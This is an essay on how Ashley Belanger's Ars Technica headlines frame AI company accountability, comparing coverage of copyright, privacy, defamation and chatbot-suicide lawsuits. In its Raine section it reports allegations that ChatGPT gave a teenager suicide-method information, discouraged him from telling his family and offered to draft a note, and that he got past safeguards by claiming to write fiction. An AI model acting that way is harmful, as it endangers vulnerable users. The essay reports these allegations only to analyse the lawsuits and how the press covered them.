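# How Ashley Belanger's AI Reporting Frames the Accountability of AI Companies

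## Belanger's reporting and how its framing can be judged

Ashley Belanger is a senior technology reporter at the news website Ars Technica. Her subjects include lawsuits against AI companies such as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Such lawsuits are one way to hold companies accountable, which means making them explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A reporter who covers these lawsuits has to decide whether to lead with the injury, the company's defence, the judge's power or the money at stake, a kind of decision that communication scholars call framing.

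Belanger's AI coverage may do four things: present courts as regulators of AI companies, doubt the companies' claims about safety, give prominence to the users and creators who are harmed, and point out gaps between what companies say in public and what they face in court. This analysis uses her headlines and other people's accounts of the events she covered, not the full text of her articles. Those sources are enough to test some claims about what she emphasizes, but far from enough to establish what she thinks.

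### Career

MIT's profile, *Ashley Belanger*, places her in the class of 2020 of its graduate programme in science writing. She then held a project fellowship with Knight Science Journalism, an MIT programme for science reporters. An older profile, Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, describes her as an investigative journalist who followed the use of science in social policy. She had reported on conditions at Florida domestic violence centres during the pandemic, with funding from the National Geographic Society, and on policy decisions about child marriage, gun control, group homes, nursing homes and prisons. Her work appeared in Teen Vogue, GBH News and The Boston Globe.

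None of that concerned AI. Many of those stories were about institutions with power over people who depend on them. This is weak evidence that she would take the same interest in people who use chatbots, because a list of topics doesn't show how a reporter covered them.

### What framing means

The communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (2015), the Danish translation of a paper he first published in 1993, defined framing as a matter of selection and salience. A writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them stand out, and so encourages readers towards a particular understanding of it. That understanding can have four parts:

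- a definition of the problem, meaning who is doing what and at what cost or benefit;
- a diagnosis of the cause;
- a moral judgment of those responsible and of the effects;
- a remedy, with reasons to think it would work.

Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy. A sentence can contain several of these four parts, though many contain none, and a frame need not include all four.

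Information is salient when readers notice it, find it meaningful and remember it. Placement and repetition make information more salient, so a headline is a sensible, though small, place to look for a frame.

A writer's omissions matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered them two programmes. One version described the choices as lives saved, either 200 for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another version described the same choices as deaths, either 400 for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 percent took the certain option. A reporter has similar latitude with a court order, since the same ruling can be described as a danger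 to the defendant or an opportunity for the claimants.

Entman located frames in four places: the writer, the text, the reader and the surrounding culture. The frames in these places need not match, so finding one in a text does not prove that the writer intended it or that readers absorbed it. Reporters can also follow all the usual rules of objectivity and still pass on a dominant frame, often one that a skilled media handler supplied.

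The *Prologue* to *Framing Public Life* cautions more generally that scholars should ask which parts of the social world the framing approach explains better and which it obscures. Applied to headlines, the approach can make every word look deliberate, when the writer may have dropped a name or a qualifier only to save space.

### One headline, part by part

On 8 August 2025, Ars Technica published an article by Belanger (2025), *AI industry horrified to face largest copyright class action ever certified*. It concerned a lawsuit that three authors had brought against Anthropic over its use of their books. A judge had certified the suit as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent many people, and Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review that order. Trade associations and other outsiders then filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

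Read literally, this headline presents the lawsuit as the industry's problem. Its grammatical subject is "AI industry," which faces a lawsuit of record size, and it doesn't mention authors, books or piracy. Eleven days earlier, Beatrice Nolan's headline in Fortune, which appears in *Bibliography* (2025), a blog's list of articles about AI, had paired "pirated books" with "business-ending" damages. A reader skimming Fortune's headline learned what Anthropic was accused of, but Belanger's headline identified the case only as a copyright case.

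The only cause given in Belanger's headline is the class certification, which Anthropic's supporters also blame. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected to an "error-ridden class certification order", and TechNet, a network of technology executives, complained of "class action lawsuit abuse". The Authors Guild (2025), a writers' organisation that filed a brief for the other side two weeks later, traced the dispute to Anthropic's "large-scale piracy" of books. Belanger's headline repeats neither side's accusation, and "certified" is a procedural word that implies no view on whether the judge was right.

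Any moral judgment has to come from "horrified", which can be read in more than one way. It may just summarize the briefs. PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted the technology groups' warning that the case "threatens an entire industry with ruinous financial liability", and observed that both groups of supporters described the stakes in near-existential terms. Compared with that language, "horrified" is a loose but not unfair summary. Yet a reader who sides with the authors could easily hear mockery in it, and an investor could hear a warning. Because Entman treats salience as a product of the interaction between a text and its reader, we cannot tell from the word alone which meaning was intended.

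The headline includes no remedy. It mentions neither the request by Anthropic's supporters that the appeals court step in nor the Authors Guild's request that it stay out. A reader already convinced that AI companies had escaped the law might see the class action itself as the remedy, but that would be the reader's own inference.

Two omissions deserve more weight than the missing remedy. Anthropic described the case in its petition as "possibly the largest" copyright class action ever, as quoted in MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*. Belanger's headline leaves out "possibly". Short headlines have little room for qualifiers, so a missing one is not evidence about the article itself.

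The more substantial omission is the support that two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, gave the appeal. MediaPost reported their support and mentioned the groups in its headline. They feared that pressure to settle would leave questions about millions of authors' rights without a proper answer. Naming only the "AI industry" makes the dispute look like a contest between companies and the law, and makes the objection look purely self-interested.

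Other outlets' headlines on the same dispute help show how unusual Belanger's was. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) appeared on 1 August, and MLex's *Tech groups urge Ninth Circuit to review class certification in authors' case* (2025) on 7 August. The clearest difference is that both focus on a legal step, while Belanger's focuses on an emotion. Readership must explain part of this, since Bloomberg Law and MLex serve lawyers and compliance staff, while Fortune, writing for a wider public, had used "business-ending".

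The emotive wording can hide how much of the content came from Anthropic's side. Anthropic itself raised the record size, and the trade associations widened the danger from one company to a whole industry. On this evidence, the headline is more dramatic than legal press coverage but not plainly hostile to AI companies.

### Headlines with a confirmed byline

Independent listings confirm Belanger's byline on two AI headlines, published eighteen days apart.

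| Date | Headline | Who suffers harm | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors | Not stated; by implication, people whose cases turn on false material | US courts |
| 8 August 2025 | AI industry horrified to face largest copyright class action ever certified | Literally, the AI industry; by implication, copyright owners | The AI industry |

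The July headline is weak evidence against the idea that Belanger presents courts as effective regulators. It suggests that courts may fail, and it mentions no AI company. But catching errors in the material before a court is a different job from controlling a company's conduct, and a reporter could think judges are bad at the first and good at the second.

Headline writers have considerable freedom in how they frame a story. Other entries in *Bibliography* from the same week concern lawyers who had filed AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist. On 25 July, the legal news service Law360 ran a headline about courts "turning up the heat" on such lawyers, which presented judges as the enforcers. The same day, The Verge ran one about a US judge's withdrawn decision, which contained errors that looked AI-generated. So any reporter covering the story could have taken the pessimistic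 view of courts, and Belanger was not the only one who did. The quotation marks around "frighteningly likely" suggest that the phrase came from a source, though somebody at Ars Technica chose to lead with it.

### Limits of the evidence

Two headlines cannot establish a pattern, and both of these come from sources that favour legal stories. The July headline appears in a list made up largely of articles on AI and the law, whose compiler drew heavily on legal news services. It is Belanger's only entry among hundreds. The August headline comes from a blog about copyright. Anyone who collected her work from such sources would find that she writes about courts, whatever else she covered. Wider listings have a similar bias, because people tend to share and save striking stories rather than routine ones.

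The word "horrified" may not be Belanger's either, since editors write the headlines at many news organisations. It could also come from house style. A page in The Washington Times' *Ars Technica* topic section describes the site's articles as often opinionated in tone. That description comes from Wikipedia and deserves little weight, but if it is right, a sharp headline on a Belanger article reflects the site's style and perhaps not hers.

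Belanger's beat also matters, because a reporter who covers litigation will write about judges, plaintiffs and damages whatever her opinions. Ars Technica also had a separate senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, from 2022 to 2026. His one entry in the same list, from June 2025, is about what AI "reasoning" does. With Edwards explaining how the models work, legal disputes may well have made up a large share of the AI stories left for other reporters.

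The best available way to judge Belanger's framing is to compare her article with another outlet's coverage of the same event. Two reporters working from the same court filing have roughly the same facts, so a difference in what they emphasize is at least partly a choice. Counting how often Belanger mentions courts proves very little because it includes no such comparison.

### Four hypotheses

Lawyers and scholars call it de facto regulation when lawsuits and settlements control what companies do without a statute written for that purpose. If Belanger frames AI litigation this way, her headlines should present a court order or settlement as the cause of a change in a company's behaviour, in cases where other outlets led with something else.

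The hypothesis also needs a baseline, because courts are only one place where people call AI companies to account. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of demands for accountability and companies' resistance to them, lists the Anthropic suit alongside disputes pursued by other means. European data protection authorities have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime after victims and their families campaigned for a law. The British actors' union Equity held a vote of its members on AI scanning, and Japanese news organisations publicly protested about AI products that answer questions without linking to the original reporting. The hypothesis would fail if Belanger gave fines, statutes and union action within her beat as much prominence as court cases.

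A reporter's doubt about a company's safety claims is hard to separate from a plaintiff's. In the Raine case, a family sued OpenAI after their teenage son's death, and their complaint attacked the company's safety record, so any accurate report of it would sound sceptical. Better evidence that the doubt is Belanger's own would be a headline, or an independent account of an article, that shows her testing a company's claim against something outside the complaint, such as the company's own documents or independent research. Headlines that repeated safety announcements without challenge would count against this hypothesis, as would wording that closely matched other outlets' coverage of the same lawsuit.

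The grammar of Belanger's headlines gives a rough test of whether her reporting pays particular attention to harmed users and creators. If it does, those people should often be the subjects of her headlines, named or at least described, where other outlets lead with the company. The August headline, about a lawsuit by injured authors, instead describes the industry's feelings and doesn't mention the authors, though one case does not refute the hypothesis.

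The hypothesis that Belanger draws attention to a gap between what companies say in public and in court combines two claims that need separate proof. Company statements and court papers can show that a gap exists, for instance in the dispute over access to ChatGPT users' logs. Showing that Belanger drew attention to it would take a headline that contrasted the two positions, or a reader's account of an article in which she did so. A company may also have an innocent reason for telling customers and a judge different things, because they ask different questions. A reporter who presented the difference as hypocrisy and one who explained it would both be framing it, but with different moral judgments.

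## Copyright lawsuits as a check on AI companies

In an August 2025 headline, Belanger presented the certification of a class action against Anthropic as the thing the AI industry had to fear. The court papers in that case, Bartz v. Anthropic, show how a lawsuit can put pressure on a company and who benefits when it does. In another dispute, between news publishers and OpenAI, judges controlled how the company handled its users' conversations before any court had decided whether it had broken the law. The OpenAI dispute can help show whether courts act as regulators, but not whether Belanger presents them that way, because neither of her confirmed headlines concerns it.

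### The ruling on fair use

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company collected books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate libraries, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Later it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put everything in a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and copied selected books from it to train the large language models behind Claude.

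Anthropic asked Judge William Alsup to rule before trial that its copying was fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. On 23 June 2025, Alsup reached different answers for different uses of the books, after weighing the rule's four factors separately for each use.

| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
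|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Strongly favours it | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The ruling on training depended heavily on Claude's output to the public. Anthropic had copied whole books, but the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users a copy or close imitation of their work. They argued that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but still rejected the argument, because copyright law does not prevent such competition. He compared their argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competition for authors.

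Anthropic defended the pirated copies as a necessary step towards lawful training. Alsup replied that the company had kept books after deciding never to train on them, that its engineers could copy them for other purposes, and that each pirated copy had displaced a sale. He ordered a trial on those copies and the damages. He added that buying a book later would not excuse the earlier theft, though it might affect the amount Anthropic owed.

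The dates in Alsup's order make it harder to claim that the lawsuit changed how Anthropic obtained books. Anthropic had already become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source. The authors sued six months later. Legal concerns clearly contributed to the change, but no judge had ordered it.

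### How certification created pressure to settle

After the June ruling the three authors had a strong claim, but it was worth at most $900,000. Owners of books registered in time can choose statutory damages, which copyright law sets per work and which require no proof of actual loss. The maximum is $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, and Alsup had counted six of the authors' books among the pirated copies.

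On 17 July, in the District Court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup allowed the plaintiffs to represent everyone who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. He limited this class to books that had an ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent number, and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. He refused to certify classes for Books3 and for the scanned books.

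Anthropic had objected that matching millions of files to their owners was impractical. Alsup answered that the company's own catalogues identified the books, and that the same evidence of mass downloading could support every owner's claim. Anthropic had also warned of "ruinous statutory damages". Alsup followed the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, which had held that judges may not refuse to certify a class because the defendant might owe huge damages. A refusal would have made it safer for a company to copy millions of books than to copy a few. Without a class, Alsup wrote, "there will likely be no action at all", since few authors could match Anthropic's resources.

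The size of the threat depended on what one counted.

| What is counted | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the pirated copies | 7 million | $150,000 | $1.05 trillion |
| Different books, as Anthropic estimated them | 5 million | $150,000 | $750 billion |
| Works finally in the class, at the maximum | 482,460 | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |
| Works finally in the class, at the ordinary minimum | 482,460 | $750 | $362 million |
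| Works finally in the class, under the settlement | 482,460 | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |

The law professor Edward Lee estimated damages of $1.05 trillion, which Nolan (2025), in *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages*, tied to six million books. At $150,000 per book, six million books would come to $900 billion, so the estimate fits seven million. Either total is far more than this class could win, because many of the downloads were duplicates or books that did not meet the registration rule.

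TechNet (2025) and four other industry groups also used the seven million figure in their brief of 7 August. They calculated that the maximum damages could exceed the annual economic output of Switzerland or any of 170 other countries. They argued more persuasively that even a small risk of such an award would force almost any defendant to settle.

Even with the smaller class, a 2 percent chance of having to pay $72.4 billion costs about as much, on average, as paying $1.5 billion for certain. A company that expected to win at trial might still prefer to settle, because it might not survive a defeat. Nolan reported that Anthropic had annual revenue of $4 billion and was worth between $60 billion and $100 billion.

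The timetable made matters worse for Anthropic, which needed the Ninth Circuit's permission to appeal against certification before the trial, due to start on 1 December. Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic complained in its petition of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits. According to Law360, the company called the situation a "death-knell".

Financial ruin was possible but unlikely for Anthropic. Alsup later explained in the District Court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that a jury could have awarded as little as $200 a work, or nothing, and that the court could have reduced an award that grossly exceeded the evidence. Luke McDonagh, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, told Nolan that he doubted the case would bankrupt Anthropic, partly because he thought the Trump administration would not let a ruling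 destroy an AI company. The pressure remained, however, because a company has reason to pay to avoid even an unlikely disaster.

Not everyone on the authors' side welcomed the class certification. Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' organisation, supported Anthropic's request to appeal it, and two library associations joined the brief. Authors Alliance pointed out that certification allowed three authors to bind the absent copyright owners of about seven million books.

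### The settlement and the people it paid

Anthropic and the authors agreed settlement terms on 25 August 2025, 39 days after certification and before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to hear the appeal. This closely matches what the industry groups had predicted, but certification was probably not the only cause. Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's defence of the pirated library. August was also the deadline for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and Alsup was about to rule on which of the company's legal communications could stay confidential.

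Belanger's headline appeared 17 days before the deal. It presented certification as the threat, and that step did give the authors most of their bargaining power. But the headline did not suggest that certification would change how AI companies behave, so it is only weak evidence that she presents courts as regulators.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, and to destroy its copies from the two pirate libraries. In return, the class gave up its claims over past downloading and copying, including copying for training. Its members can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then, according to the District Court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), rightsholders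 had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. Only 350 valid requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works, had arrived on time.

Both judges noted that $3,000 was four times the ordinary statutory minimum. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that many authors instead compared it with the maximum, of which it was 2 percent. Many resented having to share the money with their publishers, usually equally. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, but Martínez-Olguín thought that would be a windfall and awarded about $101.6 million, which left an estimated $3,127 for each claimed work.

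Other authors received nothing because nobody had registered their books in time. They can still sue Anthropic themselves, but without statutory damages they would have to prove their losses, and few could afford such a lawsuit. Some eligible owners refused the settlement, and about 100 authors and publishers sued separately. In August 2026 lawyers left out of the fee award filed two appeals, and a class member who objected to the settlement filed another. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, of about 70 percent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November.

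A reporter interested in harmed creators could therefore have told this as a story of victory or of exclusion. The headline of Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) mentions the judge, the company and the money, but no authors. Writer Beware's reading list describes Ars Technica's article on the approval as covering Anthropic's effort to block late requests to leave the class. The novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, made one such request. She told the court that she had received no Spanish translation of the notice and that a stroke had delayed her, and Martínez-Olguín let her leave. The article's subject suggests that Ars Technica paid some attention to how the process treated individual authors. However, Writer Beware does not name the article's writer, so this may not be evidence about Belanger's reporting.

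### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

Alsup had said that Bartz would have been a different case if Claude had given users infringing copies. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, wanted to search records of ChatGPT's responses to users for such copies.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* is advocacy, but it gives the main steps of the dispute. In May 2025 the Times asked for 1.4 billion conversations. It also persuaded the court to make OpenAI preserve conversations, including ones users had chosen to delete. OpenAI fought that order and later restored users' control over deletion. A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary disputes for the district judge, then ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations, about 1.4 percent of the original request.

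OpenAI argued that these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and that the Times was invading the privacy of tens of millions of people on the chance that some had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall. The magistrate judge relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case. OpenAI replied that another company's choice could not justify exposing OpenAI's users.

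The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, and OpenAI complied. It first ran a process meant to remove or mask names and other private information, and it set up controls to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. The privacy concerns led to these safeguards but did not keep the conversations out of the case. Even with names masked, people can reveal who they are through the details of what they ask.

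One of OpenAI's arguments makes the Times's request easier to defend. In February 2024, the company accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to reproduce its articles, and said that people do not use the product that way. A sample of real conversations is an obvious way to check that claim, although this does not show that the Times needed 20 million of them.

The main question in the case was still open in autumn 2026. The court had dismissed some of the Times's claims in April 2025 and more in August 2026. In October, the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without saying so. Supporters of OpenAI's fair use position filed briefs the same month.

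The preservation order is a clearer example of regulation than anything in Bartz, because it directly changed what OpenAI did with users' deleted conversations. It also set two potentially harmed groups against each other. The publishers needed the conversations to prove their case, while the users had an interest in keeping them private. A reporter could sympathize with both groups but would still have to decide whose complaint to put in the headline.

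### What courts can and cannot regulate

Lawsuits can expose conduct that companies would rather keep private. Discovery in Bartz revealed that when a copy of the pirate site Z-Library became available, an Anthropic co-founder wrote "just in time!" and a colleague answered "zlibrary my beloved". The case also showed other companies how much piracy can cost. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, most new copyright suits over books now accuse AI companies of downloading from pirate libraries, and some companies will probably buy licences they don't strictly need to avoid being sued. Lawsuits would then have changed the industry's behaviour without a new statute.

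But a settlement sets no precedent. Because Anthropic settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's rulings on piracy or certification, as TechNet had warned. Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, another judge in the same district took a different view of similar facts in Kadrey v. Meta, treating Meta's downloads from a pirate library as part of its lawful effort to train its models. An AI company can't tell from these two decisions whether downloading pirated books for training is legal, whereas a legislature could answer the question with one rule. OpenAI cites both decisions in its defence but leaves out Alsup's ruling on piracy.

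Judges can also rule only on the claims before them. Authors who objected to the Anthropic settlement asked for licensing schemes, source credits from Claude, an end to training on scanned books and the deletion of AI models. A regulator with the right powers could have considered all of these requests. Martínez-Olguín could only reply that they went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

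Walters v. OpenAI shows how little a court may be able to do when the harm is hard to prove. As the media law blog Inforrm recounts, a journalist called Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT produced a false allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

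- a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since he had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT made mistakes;
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault;
- he had no damages that he could recover.

Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for Inforrm, thinks the result was right on these facts because only one person saw the allegation and he realized it was false. She doubts that warnings will protect companies as well once people trust chatbots more, or when a false statement spreads widely. She leaves open whether defamation law can adapt or legislatures will have to act.

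The rules on damages explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. Walters had to prove his loss and couldn't, while the plaintiffs in Bartz did not have to prove theirs, because Congress had already set damages per work and class certification let them claim for hundreds of thousands of works together. So courts come closest to regulating AI companies when an existing statute sets damages for the conduct and many people can sue together. They have much less power over a company when a chatbot's output harms one person, who must prove both the company's fault and the damage.

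## Chatbot deaths and company safety claims

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued defendants including OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include wrongful death, meaning they allege that the defendants' fault caused his death. The case is a good test of whether Belanger doubts safety claims, gives prominence to harmed users and points out gaps between companies' public and legal positions, because OpenAI addressed both the public and the court about the same subject within three months.

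### The family's allegations

Raine and Raine (2025) alleged in *Complaint*, the lawsuit they filed on 26 August 2025, that their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By March he was allegedly spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. They also alleged that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see what he intended, and offered to draft a suicide note.

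Their case against OpenAI depends heavily on what the company could have known. They alleged that its moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but never ended a conversation. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text, so they argued that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations too and chose not to. They also alleged that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google event by one day, cutting months of planned safety testing to a week.

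The Raines sued for negligence and for strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Besides damages, they asked for a court order requiring measures like those a regulator might impose: age checks, parental controls, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

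Raine and Raine later added in *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had loosened its rules twice. In May 2024 it allegedly replaced an instruction to refuse questions about self-harm with one to keep listening and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's parents say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing suggests a link, but a teenager in a deepening crisis might have used the chatbot more under either set of rules.

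### OpenAI's public statements and its defence

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, and that ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to professional help. The company also admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules.

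OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI argued that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The company also relied on its terms of use. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports the company's argument that Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025) adds that the terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and included an instruction not to rely on ChatGPT as the only source of truth.

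Booth's quotations from the filing show that the misuse argument was a fallback, which defendants often include. OpenAI's main position was that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It blamed Adam's misuse, at least in part, only "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event".

OpenAI's court filing conflicts most clearly with its August statement over what the company could foresee. In the filing, OpenAI listed "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of the harm. In August, it had written that people turned to ChatGPT for life advice and that it had "learned over time" how safeguards weakened in long exchanges. Knowing both, OpenAI could hardly call a long conversation with a distressed user unforeseeable. The conflict would be less serious if OpenAI had learned about the weakness only after Adam died, but its statement gives no date for that discovery.

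The claims about referrals are easier to reconcile. In August, OpenAI gave the example of a conversation in which a correct referral was followed by a harmful answer, and the Raines acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources. More than 100 referrals may help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, but a jury can't tell from them whether the other answers were safe.

The two sides also agree to some extent that Adam got around the safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, written before OpenAI had answered, says the alleged facts "do not look good for OpenAI", but also notes that, by the family's own account, Adam often told ChatGPT he was asking for fiction he hoped to write. OpenAI considered this workaround a breach of its rules. The Raines had complained that OpenAI failed to warn people how easily its safety features could be circumvented, so they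 see it as evidence of a defective product.

On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI also published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In it, the company offered the family its sympathy and promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". It warned that its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and accused the Raines of quoting his chats selectively. It did not mention misuse or the terms of use, and this omission is the clearest gap between its public and legal positions, though not a contradiction.

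The promise of respect is hard to reconcile with how the company handled the case. Futurism reported that OpenAI's lawyers had demanded a list of the people who attended Adam's funeral, along with eulogies, photos and videos. They may have wanted to identify witnesses, but grieving parents could reasonably find the request cruel. OpenAI had also filed the full chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December it said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the family apparently wanted the public to see more of the record.

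### Headlines about the defence

ArnoldIT's *Un-Aliving Violates TOS and Some Linguistic Boundaries* (2025) quotes the Ars Technica headline "OpenAI says dead teen violated TOS when he used ChatGPT to plan suicide" (TOS means terms of service). This is not one of the two AI headlines with a confirmed Belanger byline, so it is evidence about Ars Technica, and about Belanger only if she wrote the article.

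Besides Booth in The Guardian and Davies at Euronews, several other outlets covered the same filing, including Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), PC Gamer in *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the Indian marketing site Storyboard18 in *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), and the German technology site Heise in *OpenAI*.

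| Outlet | What the headline puts first | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Adam's breach of the terms of service | OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death |
| Bloomberg Law | OpenAI's denial of blame | The misuse argument |
| Booth, The Guardian | Misuse as the cause of death | The denial, and the condition attached to the misuse argument |
| Davies, Euronews | The denial, followed by misuse | The condition attached to the misuse argument |
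| PC Gamer | Misuse as the cause, followed by the broken terms | The denial, and the condition attached to the misuse argument |
| Storyboard18 | Adam's circumvention of the safeguards | The denial and the terms of use |
| Heise | A general claim that suicide assistance is misuse | Adam, and the denial |

None of the seven headlines mentions the referrals or Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which were probably the most sympathetic parts of OpenAI's defence. Ars Technica's headline featured one of the least sympathetic parts. Its use of "dead teen" and "TOS" contrasts a death with a contract that most users never read, which makes the defence look petty without openly criticising it. In Entman's terms, the headline encourages a moral judgment of the company.

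PC Gamer's headline also featured the broken terms, and Gizmodo focused on the rules that OpenAI accused Adam of violating. Ars Technica's headline was more careful than The Guardian's or PC Gamer's in one respect, because it reported a breach of the rules without presenting OpenAI's conditional argument about cause as fact. But a reader who saw only "used ChatGPT to plan suicide" might think OpenAI had conceded the family's central allegation, when the company had denied that ChatGPT caused the death.

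The comparison gives little evidence that Ars Technica pays special attention to harmed users. Like most of the others, its headline has OpenAI as the main subject and mentions Adam as a teenager without naming him. "Dead teen" is blunter than Bloomberg Law's "Teen's Death by Suicide", and a reader could take it as anger on his behalf or as insensitivity.

Other outlets also expressed doubt about OpenAI more explicitly. PC Gamer's writer agreed in the subheading with the family's lawyer, who had called the company's response "disturbing". Heise's article began with a sarcastic remark about blaming others. Three months earlier, Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) had claimed more in its headline than in its summary, in which OpenAI acknowledged only "potential harm". A sceptical Ars Technica headline therefore cannot show that Belanger was unusually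 sceptical.

None of the compared headlines mentioned both OpenAI's defence and its public statements. Heise's article did, and it concluded from the announced safety improvements that OpenAI could not completely deny sharing responsibility. That conclusion is hasty, because a company can improve a product that did not cause a particular death. Citing the August admission about long conversations would have made Heise's argument stronger.

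### Character.AI and the free speech defence

A different defence appeared in an earlier set of cases. PolitiFact noted the 2024 lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed against Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Setzer had formed an intense attachment to one of the service's chatbots, which play fictional characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

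In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She did not rule out that protection, so the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a trial, but no appeal court decided the free speech question. OpenAI's lawyers could still try the free speech argument in California, where the Florida ruling does not bind the courts.

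### Changes after the lawsuits

OpenAI made several of the changes the Raines wanted, though no court had ordered them. Its August statement promised parental controls "soon". OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published the following week, gave a deadline of one month and said the work had "already been underway". According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the controls arrived in September and included safety notifications to parents.

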